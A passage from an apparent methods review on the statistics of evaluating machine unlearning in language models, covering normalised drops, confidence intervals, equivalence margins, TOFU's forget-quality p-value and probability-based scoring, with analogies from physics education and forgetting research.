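Smaller effects might not remain significant. As a control, Yu and colleagues added random noise to the model's internal activity, which should not remove any particular knowledge. In one condition, where the agent searched a collection of texts, the leak rate fell from 60.2% to 56.8%, and the corrected McNemar result was significant at 0.02. It probably would not have been significant with 200 independent queries instead of 600. The researchers don't count this drop as forgetting, because they also require the leak rate to fall by at least half. Analysts can avoid the problem by averaging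 each query's results over the seeds before analysing the 200 averages.

K-Bench also ranks 20 published unlearning methods on three base models, using only one seed and 200 forget queries per model. Each method gets a score from 0 to 1 that combines how little the agent leaks, how well it keeps other knowledge and whether it still works. On Mistral-7B, RMU ranks first with 0.726 and WGA second with 0.722. But RMU scored 0.753 on the same model in a separate experiment with three seeds. That difference of 0.027 is almost seven times the 0.004 gap between first and second place, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance.

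The choice of base model matters much more than the seed. A different method ranks first on each of the three base models. In the experiment that ran six methods with three seeds, differences between methods explain 64% of the variance in scores. Another 24% comes from some methods doing relatively better on particular base models, and 9% comes from the base models themselves. Seeds and everything else account for the remaining 3% or so. A researcher with a limited budget would therefore learn more about these methods by testing a second base model than by running another seed on the first.

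Asking for the same details in different words changed the leak rate on Mistral-7B by at most 2.3 points. On Qwen3.5-9B without any unlearning, rewording raised the share of queries on which the agent failed to finish properly from 32.5% to 67.0%. An agent that fails to finish may leak less even if it has lost no knowledge, so a developer who used one wording before unlearning and another afterwards could mistake these failures for removal.

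## Can drops from different starting scores be compared?

On a test with a floor of 25%, a model that scores 30% can lose at most 5 points by forgetting, while one that scores 70% can lose 45. If a method removes 80% of the relevant knowledge from both, their scores fall by 4 and 36 points, so judging by raw drop makes the method look nine times as effective on the second model. Comparing raw drops therefore makes removal look more effective on models and topics with higher starting scores.

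### The fraction removed

One remedy is to divide the drop by the largest drop that forgetting could produce. If *b* is the base model's score, *u* the unlearned model's score and *f* the floor, the fraction removed is

(*b* − *u*) / (*b* − *f*).

The fraction removed is 0 if the score hasn't changed and 1 if the score has reached the floor. If the floor is nominal chance and the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, the fraction removed equals the share of known answers that the model has lost.

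The table applies the formula to Li and colleagues' RMU results, where the raw drops were about half as large on cybersecurity as on biology.

| Model and subject | Mean drop (points) | Fraction removed, floor of 25% | Fraction removed, floor of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 32.5 | 84% | 96% |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 15.8 | 83% | 113% |
| Yi-34B, biology | 44.6 | 89% | 98% |
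| Yi-34B, cybersecurity | 20.7 | 84% | 105% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, biology | 40.8 | 82% | 91% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, cybersecurity | 21.2 | 79% | 96% |

With a floor of 25%, the two subjects look similar, so the gap in raw drops mostly reflects the different starting scores. With a floor of 30%, the method seems to have worked better on cybersecurity for all three models. Two of the fractions exceed 100%, which means those scores fell below the floor. Judging by the filtered models, the floor for biology may be nearer 40%, which would put all three biology fractions above 100%.

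A one-point error in the floor changes the fraction by roughly the fraction divided by *b* − *f*. That is about 2 percentage points for Zephyr-7B's biology result and more than 4 for its cybersecurity result. The error is larger when the base model scored only slightly above the floor. If a model fell from 30% to 25%, the fraction of knowledge lost is 100% with a floor of 25%, but 125% with a floor of 26%.

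### Anthropic's 33% reduction

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a fraction of this kind for models built at Anthropic. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on all the data and the other on data from which a classifier had removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared two separately trained models rather than one model before and after unlearning, but the fraction is calculated the same way.

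Accuracy on WMDP questions was 33.7±0.4% without filtering and 30.8±0.4% with it. Random guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model beat it by 8.7 points. The drop of 2.9 points is a third of that margin, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33% reduction relative to the 25% baseline.

The paper doesn't define ±0.4. If it is a standard error, and the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 22% to 44%. If it is a 95% margin, the interval is about 28% to 39%. Both readings imply unusually precise scores, since asking all 3,668 WMDP questions once would give each score a standard error of about 0.8 points. The smaller figure probably comes from averaging over repeated prompts or leaves out the noise from the choice of questions. With standard errors of 0.8, the interval would widen to between 12% and 55%.

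The floor matters even more. If the floor were 30%, the same 2.9-point drop would be 78% of the possible drop. If the filter had caught every relevant document, the filtered model would be a control never trained on the material, so its score of 30.8% would be the floor and the reduction would be 100%.

Variation between training runs also adds uncertainty. If each model's score had a standard deviation of one point across runs, the interval of 22% to 44% would widen to roughly 4% to 62%. One of the three filters that Chen and colleagues tried slightly raised the score on hazardous questions, even though it added a second classifier that had done better on labelled synthetic examples. They suggest this happened because real documents differ from the synthetic ones, but chance differences between training runs might also have contributed.

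The choice of filter threshold could also exaggerate the reduction. The classifier rates how harmful each document is, and the filter removes those rated above the threshold. Chen and colleagues plotted results for several thresholds and gave the 33% figure for one of them, 0.939, at which harmless abilities showed no significant drop. If chance lowered the hazardous score at that threshold and this influenced their choice, the reported reduction is too large, as it would be if a developer reported the lowest-scoring of many checkpoints.

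### Fieller's interval

The usual interval for a ratio extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. This works when the denominator is large compared with its error, but it can mislead when the base model's score is close to the floor. Fieller's method avoids the problem by testing each possible fraction.

Suppose the true fraction removed is *φ*. The unlearned model should then keep 1 − *φ* of the base model's lead over the floor, so the expected value of

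(1 − *φ*)(*b* − *f*) − (*u* − *f*)

is zero. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated and have variances *v*_b and *v*_u, the variance of this expression is

(1 − *φ*)²*v*_b + *v*_u.

Fieller's interval contains every value of *φ* for which the expression lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero. If paired results have correlated errors, the analyst also subtracts 2(1 − *φ*) times their covariance from the variance. For Anthropic's scores, with standard errors of 0.4, this method gives the same interval as the usual one, 22% to 44%, because the unfiltered model's lead of 8.7 points is almost 22 times its standard error.

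Suppose a base model scores 29% on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions and falls to 26% after unlearning. With a floor of 25%, unlearning removed an estimated 75% of its knowledge. The table shows results for three other values.

| Fraction tested | What it would mean | Value of the expression (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | All the knowledge is gone | −1 | 2.2 |
| 0% | Nothing has changed | 3 | 3.1 |
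| −200% | The model's lead over the floor has tripled | 11 | 7.1 |

All three are within 1.96 standard errors of zero, and so is every other number, so the interval is unbounded in both directions. The base model's lead of four points is only 1.8 standard errors, so the data can't rule out that it had no relevant knowledge, in which case there would be nothing to take a fraction of. The usual method obscures this by giving an interval of −35% to 185%, which is absurdly wide but finite.

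In general, the interval is bounded only if the base model's score is significantly above the floor. If the developer estimated the floor from a control model, the significance test must also account for the error in that estimate. A bounded interval can still be wide. With the same two scores on 1,273 questions, Fieller's interval would run from −22% to 140%. For Zephyr-7B's biology result, which started much higher on the same number of questions, the interval is 77% to 91% with a floor of 25%. A developer whose base model starts near the floor should report the raw drop and its margin of error instead of the fraction.

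### Normalised gain in physics teaching

Physics teachers have the same problem at the top of the scale, because a class that starts with a high score has little room to improve. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, compiled results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, who took a test of basic mechanics at the start and end. The classes' average starting scores ranged from 18% to 71%. Hake divided each class's average gain by the largest gain it could have made:

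(score after − score before) / (100% − score before).

This normalised gain averaged 0.23 in traditional courses and 0.48 in courses where students discussed problems and got immediate feedback. Its correlation with the starting score was 0.02, compared with −0.49 for the raw gain. Hake saw the low correlation as support for using normalised gain to compare very different groups of students.

Later researchers disagreed about whether normalised gain is independent of the starting score. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) found a correlation of 0.43 between the two in data from 89 science and mathematics courses. Their alternative, Cohen's *d*, divides the change by the standard deviation of the scores, and its correlation with the starting score was −0.11. The choice of measure changed their conclusions about fairness.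 Men started with higher scores than women in 41 of 43 courses. They appeared to learn more than women in 33 of the 43 when measured by normalised gain, but in 22 when measured by Cohen's *d*.

However, *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (2016), which covers about 50,000 students, finds no correlation between a class's starting score and its normalised gain after allowing for the test and teaching method. *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used* (2024) attributes such correlations to measurement error in the two tests.

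Dividing by the room to fall doesn't correct for regression to the mean, because measurement error similarly affects the fraction removed. Suppose a base model's true score is 40% on every topic, the floor is 25%, and unlearning removes half the knowledge, which lowers each true score to 32.5%. A topic on which the base model was lucky and scored 45% would seem to have lost 62.5% of its knowledge, compared with only 25% for a topic on which it was unlucky and scored 35%.

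Cohen's *d*, the drop divided by the standard deviation of the question results, does not make unlearning results comparable across starting scores. If a model loses all the tested knowledge and its score falls to 25%, *d* is about 0.76 if it started at 60%, but only 0.11 if it started at 30%. Like the raw drop, *d* is much smaller for complete removal when the base model knew little.

Guessing is less of a problem for physics teachers than for developers. In *Correcting the Normalized Gain for Guessing*, Stewart and Stewart (2010) had students mark each answer as sure or guessed, and offered half a point for a correct guess with no penalty for a wrong one. On a test of electricity and magnetism, counting only the sure answers cut the average starting score from 29.7% to 9.0%, but the normalised gain stayed at 0.52. The usual correction for guessing leaves a perfect score unchanged and multiplies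 every other score's distance from it by the same factor, which cancels in the normalised gain. The fraction removed uses distances from the floor, so if the developer has the floor wrong, the error doesn't cancel.

Physics researchers calculate normalised gain either by dividing the class's average gain by its average room to improve, or by calculating this ratio for each student and averaging the results. Nissen and colleagues note that a student's ratio can't exceed 1 but can fall to about −32, so a few students with high starting scores can drag down the average. *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used* finds that averaging individual ratios gives a biased result, while the ratio of averages is unbiased in large samples.

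Developers who combine topics must also choose between averaging the fractions removed and combining the questions first. Suppose a model falls from 65% to 33% on one topic and rises from 27% to 28% on another of equal size. With a floor of 25%, the fractions removed are 80% and −50%, which average 15%. Combining the questions first gives a fall from 46% to 30.5%, or 74% removed. The 74% figure is the better summary because the model had almost no knowledge of the second topic to lose, and the one-point rise could easily be noise.

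Ratios with small denominators may be too erratic for their averages to mean much. *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains* (Coletta, 2023) reports that Burkholder and colleagues argued that the normalised gains of physics classes approximately follow a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are so common that it has no mean or standard deviation. Coletta disputes this for physics classes, most of which start well short of 100%. The warning is more relevant to unlearning, where base models often score close to the floor.

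### Forgetting after unequal learning

Psychologists have argued about a closely related question, whether people forget well-learned material more slowly. *Evaluating Forgetting Curves* (Loftus, 1985) describes three experiments that Slamecka and McElree published in 1983. People learned verbal material to one of two levels and took tests after delays of up to five days. Both groups' scores fell by about the same amount, so Slamecka and McElree concluded that the rate of forgetting doesn't depend on how well people first learned the material. In *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, Rivera-Lares, Baddeley and Della Sala (2024) write that their earlier results with verbal material were consistent with this conclusion.

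Loftus objected that equal drops needn't mean equal forgetting, and drew an analogy with radioactive decay. If two lumps of the same material weigh 20 and 10 units, the larger loses twice as much weight at first, although both decay at the same rate. After 0.69 days in this example, the larger lump weighs 10 units and then loses weight exactly as the smaller one did at the start.

Loftus therefore proposed comparing how long memory takes to fall from one score to another. In data from 1929, people who had practised a list for twice as long as they needed to master it took 4.1 days to fall from 4.65 remembered items to 2.05, while those who had practised for one and a half times as long as needed took 3.0 days. By this measure, forgetting was slower after more learning, and Loftus found the same pattern in four other studies, including Slamecka and McElree's own.

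Wixted (1990), in *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, showed that the same two curves can give three different answers about which shows faster forgetting. In one example, the number of items remembered falls from 10 towards a floor of 4 after more learning, and from 5 towards a floor of 1 after less. Forgetting is faster after more learning if measured by items lost per day, slower if measured by the time needed to fall from one score to another, and equally fast if measured by the proportion of forgettable items lost per day. Wixted argued that these answers don't conflict, because they describe different properties that researchers had given the same name.

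The raw drop in an unlearning study corresponds to Slamecka and McElree's measure, and the fraction removed corresponds to Wixted's proportional measure. Loftus's method would require the developer to save checkpoints during unlearning and count the training steps each topic takes to fall from, say, 40% to 30%. Stretching or squeezing the score scale can't change the result, because the same two scores are used for every topic.

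This approach also has limits. Loftus pointed out that forgetting curves flatten near the floor, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the time. The method assumes that equal scores mean equal states of memory, which is false for two topics with different floors. It may also be false for a model that has unlearned down to 40% and one that never scored higher, since the first may still store knowledge it no longer shows. Training steps aren't equivalent across unlearning methods, so a developer could instead rank methods by how many points of MMLU accuracy the model loses as each one lowers the forget score from 40% to 30%.

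### Which conclusions survive a change of scale?

The argument about forgetting reflects a general problem with comparing changes. Two changes can be equal on one scale but unequal on another, even when neither scale is wrong. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a 100-kilometre car journey. Driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. They regard floor effects as one symptom of this problem, which can also arise in the middle of a scale.

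Suppose a model's score falls after unlearning from 80% to 60% on common facts and from 50% to 35% on rare ones. Guessing alone would score 25%. The odds in the last row are the number of known answers divided by the number of unknown ones, after correcting for guessing.

| Measure | Common facts | Rare facts | Which lost more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop | 20 points | 15 points | Common |
| Fraction removed | 36% | 60% | Rare |
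| Fall in the odds of knowing an answer | 68% | 69% | Almost equal |

An interaction occurs when the size of one effect depends on another variable, as when unlearning lowers scores more on common facts than on rare ones. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained that this difference may shrink, vanish or reverse on another scale unless the lines cross or touch when the scores are graphed. Lines that cross will still cross on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. More recently, Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list bounded scales with floor effects among the situations in which interactions can appear or disappear.

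If developers apply two methods to the same base model and test them on the same questions, the method that leaves the lower score has the larger drop on every such scale, so they can rank the methods without choosing between raw drops and fractions, at least while both scores are above the floor.

Comparing topics or models is harder, because a firm conclusion requires one of them to start higher and finish lower than the other. In all three models that Li and colleagues tested with RMU, the biology score was higher than the cybersecurity score both before and after, so we can't tell from the scores alone which subject lost more knowledge. On biology, Yi-34B started 11.6 points above Zephyr-7B and finished 0.5 points below it, but half a point is well within the noise, so this comparison isn't firm either.

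When Yu and colleagues tested 20 methods in K-Bench, a different one came first on each of three base models. If those differences are larger than the noise, rescaling the scores could not make one method the best on all three. Averaging drops across base models would hide the changes in ranking and give extra weight to the models with the highest starting scores. Ranking the methods separately on each base model avoids both problems.

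### Lord's paradox

Comparing only topics with equal starting scores can mislead. Frederic Lord described the problem in 1967 with the example of a university that weighs its students in September and again in June to study the effects of its dining halls. Individual weights change, but the men's average weight stays the same, and so does the women's. One statistician compares the average gains, which are both zero, and finds no difference between the sexes. Another compares men and women who weighed the same in September and finds that the men gained more.

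Both descriptions of the data are correct. If a man and a woman weigh the same, he is probably light for a man and she is probably heavy for a woman, and each one's weight tends to move back towards the average for their sex. Whether the diet affected men and women differently depends on what they would have weighed without it, which we can't tell from the data.

The same disagreement can arise over unlearning. Suppose a base model averages 60% on topics made up of common facts and 40% on topics made up of rare ones, and half the variation in topic scores within each group is noise. A developer then tests the model again, with fresh guesses but no loss of knowledge. Both averages stay the same. But among topics that scored 50% on the first test, the common-fact topics will average 55% on the second and the rare-fact topics 45%. An analyst who matched topics by starting score would conclude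 that rare facts were easier to remove, although the model had lost neither kind. Unlike Lord's university, a developer can check for this by running a sham procedure on the base model and seeing whether the same pattern appears.

Lord concluded that no statistical procedure could be relied on to allow for differences that existed beforehand, but Overall disagreed, citing simulations of groups that started at different levels. In these simulations, comparing simple differences did not produce too many false alarms, but adjusting for starting scores or measuring percentage change did. The fraction removed is a kind of percentage change, measured from the floor instead of from zero, so comparing this fraction between common and rare facts may also produce too many false alarms.

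But the simulations tested whether treatment changed the gap between two groups, and complete removal always changes that gap. If scores on both kinds of fact fall to a floor of 25%, the 20-point gap disappears. A test of simple differences would correctly show that scores fell further on common facts, even though the model had lost all its knowledge of both kinds.

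## How can a test show that nothing is left?

Developers who claim complete removal often argue that the unlearned model's score isn't significantly above the floor. This is weak evidence, because almost any model can meet that standard on a short test.

Suppose an unlearned model scores 27% on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, and the floor is 25%. The two-point excess is less than one standard error, so it could easily be luck. But the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true score, which is the observed score plus 1.645 standard errors, is about 30.6%. The developer therefore can't rule out that the model still knows about 7% of the answers, which would add more than five points to its score.

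On 40 questions, a model has to get at least 16 right for its score to be significantly above 25%. A model with a true score of 35%, which knows about 13% of the answers, would fall short of that about 70% of the time and seem to know nothing. If a model passes whenever its score is not significantly above 25%, a developer can improve its chance of passing by asking fewer questions.

### Reversing the burden of proof

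An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that a relevant amount of knowledge remains, and the developer has to disprove it. In the words of *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), "Equivalence must be demonstrated." For hazardous knowledge, only an excess above the floor matters, so a one-sided version is enough:

1. Before testing, choose a margin, the largest excess over the floor that would be negligible.
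2. Assume that the model's true score is at least the floor plus the margin.
3. Test the model and calculate the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true score.
4. If the bound is below the floor plus the margin, reject the assumption and conclude that any excess is smaller than the margin. Otherwise, the test hasn't shown this.

Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test because they use it to show that a new treatment isn't worse than an old one by more than a set margin.

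A full equivalence test, which suits privacy requests, also checks that the score isn't too far below the floor. The developer runs a one-sided test in each direction and has to pass both. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) proves that this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margins.

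A published result shows how the two approaches differ. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%. With 1,987 questions and a floor of 25%, the new score is not quite significantly above the floor. Its upper confidence bound is 28.1%, so the model would pass an equivalence test with a margin of five points but fail one with a margin of two.

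Even if a model passed the test, that would show only how it answers. GUARD-IT, Turani and colleagues' method, redirects the model's internal activity while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged, so the knowledge is still stored there.

Failing an equivalence test isn't evidence of a difference. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether unlearned models were equivalent to the originals on material they were meant to keep, with a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. No comparison passed, and the paper cites this to support its conclusion that unlearning doesn't restore the models' earlier behaviour. But one of the failed comparisons was a fall from 1.0 to 0.979, which is well inside the margin and, with such small samples, inconclusive. To show a relevant difference, the whole confidence interval would have to lie outside the margins.

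### How large should the margin be?

If removal is complete and the floor is known to be 25%, the number of questions needed for 80% power is

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 × 0.75 / *δ*²,

where *δ* is the margin.

| Margin | Share of answers the model could still know | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.3% | 11,600 |
| 2 points | 2.7% | 2,900 |
| 3 points | 4.0% | 1,290 |
| 5 points | 6.7% | 460 |
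| 10 points | 13.3% | 120 |

A one-sided test needs about 2,900 questions to show that a model scores less than two points above the 25% floor, more than twice the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. With only those 1,273, a model that had lost all its biology knowledge would pass about half the time. A two-sided test with the same margin would need about 4,000 questions. If the model's true score were 26%, even the one-sided test would need about 12,000, because the score would be only one point below the 27% limit.

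The margin also has to be small compared with what the base model knew. If the base model scores 30%, only five points above the 25% expected from guessing, it would usually pass with a margin of ten points before any unlearning. With a margin of two points, the unlearned model could pass while keeping 40% of the original knowledge. To show that at least 80% is gone, the developer needs a margin of one point and about 11,600 questions. If the base model scores 60%, the developer can show the same with a margin of seven points and about 240 questions.

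Developers have to choose the equivalence margin before they see the results, because a small change in it can reverse the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models by their prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were equivalent with a margin of 0.03.

Researchers justify their margins in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses a margin of three points on a 100-point scale, partly because that is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. It also reports results for margins of five and seven points, but smaller margins would have been more informative, because any result that passes at three points must also pass at five and seven.

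In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) based a five-point margin on the variation between random seeds. This makes sense if the goal is to match a retrained model, since retrained models also vary between seeds. It makes less sense for hazardous knowledge, where the margin should depend on how much remaining knowledge would be dangerous. A margin based on seed variation would be wider for a noisier procedure, even if the danger were the same.

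One study shows why the choice of reference matters. It used three methods to make image classifiers forget one class of pictures, then measured how well the class could still be recovered from the models' internal activity. On one dataset, recovery was equivalent across the three methods, but about 52 points higher than in a model retrained without the class.

A developer who can't justify a margin can report the upper bound instead. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this by reporting the smallest margin that its data would support. The study had more than 11,000 paired trials, so a conventional test would have found even trivial effects significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that a margin reported this way rules out larger effects but doesn't establish equivalence, because nobody decided in advance that effects of that size were negligible. For GUARD-IT's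 cybersecurity result, if the floor is 25%, a developer could say that any remaining knowledge is worth less than 3.1 points.

### What changes when the floor is an estimate?

If the floor comes from a never-trained control, its error adds to the unlearned model's. Suppose both models answer the same questions and their true scores are equal. The number of questions needed is then

*n* = 6.18 × *d*/*δ*²,

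where *d* is the share of discordant questions. If both models guess independently and score 25%, *d* is 37.5%, and a margin of two points requires about 5,800 questions, twice as many as with a known floor. If both score 40% and their answers are unrelated, the number is about 7,400. But two models that use the same clues will often be right on the same questions. If only 20% of the questions are discordant, about 3,100 are enough.

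Adding more questions can't remove the variation between training runs. Suppose the scores of control models never trained on the knowledge vary with a standard deviation of one point for reasons unrelated to the questions, which is plausible given the spread among O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. A test with one control then can't reach 80% power for any margin below about 2.5 points. A developer who needs a smaller margin has to train more controls.

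### What does a score of zero prove?

On open-ended questions, such as those asking for a birth date or an address, a model without the knowledge would score close to zero. If the model answers none of *n* independent questions correctly, the 95% upper bound on its true rate of correct answers is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no correct answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

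A model that gets none of 200 questions right could still answer up to 1.5% of such questions correctly. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 300 questions with no correct answers, and ruling out 0.1% takes 3,000. To rule out that a model still knows 2.7% of the answers, a test needs about 110 open questions, all answered wrong, or 2,900 multiple-choice questions with four options.

The bound rises quickly if the model gets a few answers right. In K-Bench, Yu and colleagues call suppression complete if the leak rate is significantly lower than before and no higher than 2%. On 200 queries, that allows four leaks, which gives an upper bound of about 4.5%. Their most effective method leaked on 0.3% of 600 queries, which gives an upper bound of about 1% if those results are independent.

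A rate of zero can also mean the model has stopped working. In one of Yu and colleagues' controls, the private details were in the agent's prompt or in files it could search, and the researchers loaded an add-on trained on other people's details. The agent failed with a formatting error on 92.8% of queries and leaked nothing. With 600 queries for each location, the rule of three would put the leak rate below 0.5%, even though the agent had direct access to the answers.

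### TOFU's forget quality

Some benchmarks treat a non-significant difference as success. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure called forget quality for its questions about invented authors. For each question, it divides the average probability that the model gives to five wrong answers by the probability the model gives to a paraphrase of the right one, after adjusting for length. The measure then compares these ratios with those of a model that was never trained on the authors to be forgotten.

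The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 50% of one model's ratios are below some value but only 20% of the other's are, the largest gap is at least 0.30. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

Maini and colleagues interpret a high p-value as strong forgetting and call forget quality "a measure of the confidence" that the distributions are the same. But a p-value can also be high because the test had too few questions to detect a difference. According to *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), forget quality is approximately

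2 × exp(−*nD*²),

where *n* is the number of forget questions and *D* is the gap. For the same gap, more questions mean a lower forget quality. The table shows the effect for TOFU's three standard forget sets, with 0.05 as the pass mark. The figure of 0.77 comes from the exact test, because the approximation is less accurate for high p-values.

| Authors to forget | Questions | Largest gap that passes | Forget quality if the gap is 0.15 |
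|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.135 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.095 | 0.0002 |

GUARD-IT's results show that the number of questions alone can change a test's verdict. On a small Llama model, its forget quality, which is a p-value, was 0.77 with 40 questions and 0.0014 with 200. Turani and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the larger set being harder to unlearn and partly to the test's greater power. The p-values imply gaps of about 0.15 and 0.19, so the model did match the reference slightly less well on the larger set. But with 200 questions the model would have failed even with a gap of 0.15, and with 40 it would have passed easily with a gap of 0.19.

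The test also assumes that the two models' results are independent, but both models answer the same questions. This tends to make the gap between their results smaller than separate questions would, so the test is even easier to pass.

Maini and colleagues warn that a model that outputs gibberish can get a high forget quality. They rely on a separate score for general usefulness to expose this, but it doesn't always work. Turani and colleagues found that another method, PDU, passed with a forget quality of 0.58 on a larger Llama model. The model's usefulness score had fallen only from 0.67 to 0.64, but a gibberish classifier showed that its answers to forget questions had become much less coherent.

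*DP2Unlearning* (2025) also treats a p-value of at least 0.05 as good forgetting, and defends the threshold by citing its dataset of 4,000 items. But the test's power depends on the number of forget questions, which is at most 400 in TOFU's standard sets. *CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark that adds pictures of invented authors, found that the p-value didn't consistently rise or fall as forgetting increased, and replaced it with a measure of the distance between the distributions.

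Reporting the gap itself would also let developers set a margin based on how much models differ when neither has seen the material. Maini and colleagues compared two such models and got a p-value of 0.87, which implies a gap of about 0.06 on 200 questions. The margin would apply to only one scoring method, because *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) finds that forget quality depends strongly on whether researchers use the original or paraphrased answers.

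### The opposite problem in SALMUBench

The same criterion becomes almost impossible to meet when the forget set is large. In *SALMUBench*, Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) test unlearning in CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. They trained one model on about 400 million ordinary image-caption pairs, and another on the same data plus about 60,000 pairs linking invented people to details such as phone numbers. An unlearning method has to make the second model forget 30,468 of those pairs, and the ideal result on every statistical test is a p-value of at least 0.05.

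With 30,468 pairs, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of just over 0.01 is significant, whereas on TOFU's smallest set the gap must be just over 0.30. All nine methods in the main results get a significant result on all five measures of forgetting. Yet four of them match the clean model to three decimal places on a score for finding the right caption among 2,001. Rounding may hide real differences, but a test on this many pairs would also detect trivial ones.

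Elsewhere in the study, a small sample has the reverse effect, leaving a much larger gap non-significant. Selvas-Sala and colleagues compared 100 synthetic faces with 100 real ones to check that they were similar. With one of their models, the gap was 0.17 and the p-value 0.11, so they describe the distributions as statistically indistinguishable. On the forget set, a gap about one-fifteenth that size would be significant. They acknowledge that the small sample limits the power of this check.

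They also tested an independent CLIP model that had never seen the invented people, which provides what a developer would need to set a margin. Its caption-finding score differed from the clean model's by 0.003, and its average image-caption similarity differed by 0.007. With those differences as margins, six of the nine methods would be close enough to the clean model on caption-finding, but none would be on similarity. This comparison is more useful than 45 significant results, although one pair of models is a weak basis for a margin.

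### When properly retrained models fail

A sensitive test can even reject a model that was retrained without the data. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) trained an image classifier and used several methods to make it forget ten pictures. They then used two-sample tests, which check for any difference between distributions, to compare the resulting models with one retrained from scratch.

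The four tests were also run on two other models retrained without the ten pictures, one with a different batch size and one with half as many training steps. Neither model could have retained anything from those pictures, yet three of the tests rejected both models every time because the changes in training had also changed the models' behaviour.

Allowing a small difference didn't solve the problem. With a tolerance of 0.1 on the distance measure, the test still always rejected the model trained for fewer steps, but rejected two of the unlearning methods, pruning and SSD, only 10% of the time. A tolerance is useful only if it applies to a measure of what the model retains, and this measure covered every kind of difference.

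Ribero and colleagues instead propose a three-sample test, which also includes the original model. It checks whether the unlearned model is closer to the original than to the retrained one. This test never rejected the two retrained models and always rejected the models unlearned with pruning and SSD.

Passing the three-sample test doesn't show that nothing is left. The test starts by assuming that unlearning worked, so a method can pass because the sample was too small to show that it failed. The standard is also low, since a model only has to be closer to the retrained model than to the original. If a base model scores 60% and the floor is 25%, an unlearned model that scores 42% is closer to the floor, although it has kept almost half of the knowledge. A stricter test would assume that more than 10% of the knowledge remains and require the developer to disprove that. If the floor is known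 and removal was complete, this test would need about 950 four-option questions for this base model, and about 46,000 for a base model that scored 30%.

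## Do finer measures than right or wrong detect weak knowledge better?

Testing for weak knowledge takes so many questions partly because right-or-wrong scoring discards most of the information in each answer. A language model gives every option a probability, but the score records only whether the correct option had the highest one. A model that gives the correct option 40% and a wrong one 45% gets the same zero as a model with no knowledge of the answer.

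The table shows an invented test of four questions, each with four options.

| Question | Correct option, before | Strongest wrong option, before | Correct option, after | Strongest wrong option, after | Result both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 45% | 30% | Right |
| 2 | 40% | 45% | 28% | 30% | Wrong |
| 3 | 35% | 38% | 24% | 30% | Wrong |
| 4 | 31% | 30% | 27% | 26% | Right |

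Accuracy is 50% before and after, so the mean drop is zero. But the average probability the model assigns to the correct option falls from 49% to 31%, most of the way to the 25% expected from a model without the knowledge.

Averaging probabilities can also remove the noise that guessing adds to scores. With right-or-wrong scoring and fresh guesses, detecting complete removal from a base model that scores 30% takes about 1,248 questions. If the model gives each option 25% whenever it doesn't know the answer, guessing adds no noise to the average probability, and about 110 questions are enough. Asking each question a very large number of times would also remove the noise, but reading the probabilities takes only one pass. The advantage disappears if the model guesses confidently, because putting nearly all the probability on one letter is effectively the same as picking it.

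### Scoring the answer instead of the letter

A developer can also measure the probability the model assigns to the text of the correct answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Researchers usually convert this to a negative log-likelihood by taking the logarithm and reversing the sign, and they often divide the result by the answer's length. A higher value means the model assigns the answer a lower probability. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 50% and 20%, its probability is 10% and its negative log-likelihood is 2.30, or 1.15 per token.

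Cloze scoring tests a model on multiple-choice questions without showing it the options. The developer calculates the likelihood the model assigns to each option's text, corrects for length, and counts the question as right if the correct option is the most likely. O'Brien and colleagues used this method on 1,076 of WMDP's biology questions, leaving out those that make sense only when the options are visible, such as those with "All of the above". Their filtered models scored at about chance, so cloze scoring largely avoids the above-chance scores that models can get through shortcuts. It still reduces each answer to right or wrong, unless the developer also reports the likelihoods.

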